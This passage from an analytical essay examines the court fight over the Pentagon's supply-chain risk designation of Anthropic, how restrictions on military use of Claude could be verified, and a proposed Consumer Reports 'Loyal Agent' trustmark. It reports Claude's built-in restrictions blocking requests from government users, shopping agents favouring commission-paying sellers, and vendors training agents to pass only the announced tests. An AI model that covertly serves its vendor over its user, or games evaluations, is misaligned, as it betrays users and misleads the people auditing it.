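| Who counts as a risk under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
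| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |

The California judge had good evidence about motive. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services as essential to national security just before declaring the company a danger to it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon would be unlikely to negotiate to buy more software from a company it suspected of sabotage.

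The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reasoned that the Pentagon could fear further refusals because the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, under this reading, building restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, even with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

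The Pentagon also suggested at first that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. It later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

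The Pentagon had a better argument about future versions of Claude. At the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said that AI in three months would be totally different from today's. A certificate should expire when a vendor changes models for the same reason. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The difficulty of judging future models is a reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly rather than exclude one supplier.

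The D.C. Circuit's ruling discourages vendors from building limits into their models that the Pentagon doesn't want. Such limits are easier to enforce than contract clauses, but the Pentagon can now cite them as a reason to exclude the vendor. A military customer could still order a model that refuses certain tasks.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar other federal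 agencies from buying it (myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

### How other customers reacted

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Within days, deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars were delayed, and some customers cancelled contracts. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

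These figures come from Anthropic's declarations to the California court, where it had to show serious harm. But on 5 March, Amodei (2026) publicly told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Both statements could be true, since a designation can be narrow in law and still frighten companies that want government work.

Either way, the figures are weak evidence of whether customers liked the two restrictions. A contractor that drops Claude to protect its Pentagon business would do so whatever it thought of autonomous weapons. Sales before the dispute are slightly more informative. Anthropic's annualised revenue from the public sector quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January 2026, while both restrictions were in force. The customers were probably buying Claude for its capabilities, but the restrictions evidently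 didn't deter many of them.

### Could anyone have checked?

The shop's refund cap limits what an agent does for the shop. Anthropic's two restrictions limited what the buyer could do with the model, which is much harder for a vendor to verify. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. The version of Claude for national security users gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the scoring software can't block anything. If the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions and then broken them, Anthropic would probably have learned about it only from a whistle-blower or a newspaper.

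Inspectors could partly verify a ban on autonomous weapons. The D.C. Circuit describes an autonomous strike as one in which Claude identifies a target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches the weapon. Because the launch is a discrete event, like a payment, the weapon's control software could reject any launch order that lacked an officer's digital signature. An inspector with security clearance could read that software, try to bypass its controls, and compare its logs with the weapons fired.

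This would prove that an officer approved each launch, but not that she considered it. An officer who has to approve 80 targets in a shift may become as careless as the Claude Code testers who approved dangerous commands. The contract would also have to specify whether the ban applied when Claude only chose the targets and another program launched the weapons.

Mass surveillance has no single step, like a launch, that software could block. Suppose 200 analysts each use Claude to look up 50 Americans a day. Over 250 working days they would run 2.5 million searches, although each analyst's work may look like an ordinary investigation. To detect the pattern, an inspector would have to combine everyone's records, and the two sides would first have to agree on how many people must be looked up before surveillance counts as "mass".

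The Pentagon would never give a certifier of Anthropic's choosing this kind of access. The Pentagon's inspector general might be an acceptable compromise, since that office already investigates classified programmes and could report whether the restrictions were followed, without describing any operations. But Anthropic would then rely on an official of the government it wanted to restrain.

Buyers also have trouble comparing one vendor's restrictions with another's. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's reported "safety layer" "safety theater". He may have been right, but he had a motive to criticize the deal because Anthropic had just lost the customer to OpenAI. Outsiders can't easily check his claim because the evidence is in classified systems.

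### A trustmark for loyal agents

The Pentagon could negotiate over a single clause for months, but a person who downloads a shopping agent has to accept the vendor's terms or go without. Consumers therefore need someone to make demands for them. Consumer Reports, the American nonprofit known for testing products, is exploring whether it could do this with the GliaNet Alliance, which asks companies to pledge to act in their users' interests. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop on a possible "Loyal Agent" trustmark.

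Loyalty differs from a limit on autonomy, because an agent can stay within a $200 mandate and still choose the shop that pays its vendor a commission. Workshop participants disagreed about whether a loyal agent must only avoid harming its user or must actively advance her interests. They also disagreed about whether to have three grades or a simple pass mark.

The label experiments support using a pass mark with a few concrete facts beside it, rather than a grade. The more detailed sycophancy warning lowered trust about as much as the shorter one, so shoppers may pay little attention to the difference between two grades of loyalty. But people did respond to specific practices, such as the sale of their data. "Earns no commission on what it buys" and "asks before spending more than $50" would probably mean more to them than "Loyalty Level 2".

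Some kinds of disloyalty would be easy to test for. A tester could ask an agent 1,000 times to choose between two equally good flights at the same price, only one of which pays the agent's vendor a commission, and vary the order in which they appear. An agent that ignored commissions would pick the commission-paying flight about 500 times, and would pick it 560 times or more in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. The vendor might train its agent to behave well on flights, so the tester should also run unannounced tests with hotels, insurance and washing machines.

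The workshop considered several possible certifiers, including Consumer Reports itself, a new professional association and a movement like B Corp, which certifies companies for their social and environmental standards. Consumer Reports normally buys the products it tests and doesn't need the manufacturer's permission, so it could publish results for every popular agent, including those whose vendors would never apply for a trustmark. That would avoid TRUSTe's problem of attracting the wrong applicants, but charging vendors for the mark would compromise Consumer Reports' independence.

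The project is at an early stage, and Consumer Reports is still asking whether consumers and businesses want such a mark. Its next steps include research into which trustmarks work for consumers and a handbook that turns duties of care and loyalty into business practices. To measure demand, a sales trial could be more informative than another survey. Consumer Reports could offer shoppers the same agent with and without the mark at different prices and count how many pay extra for it.
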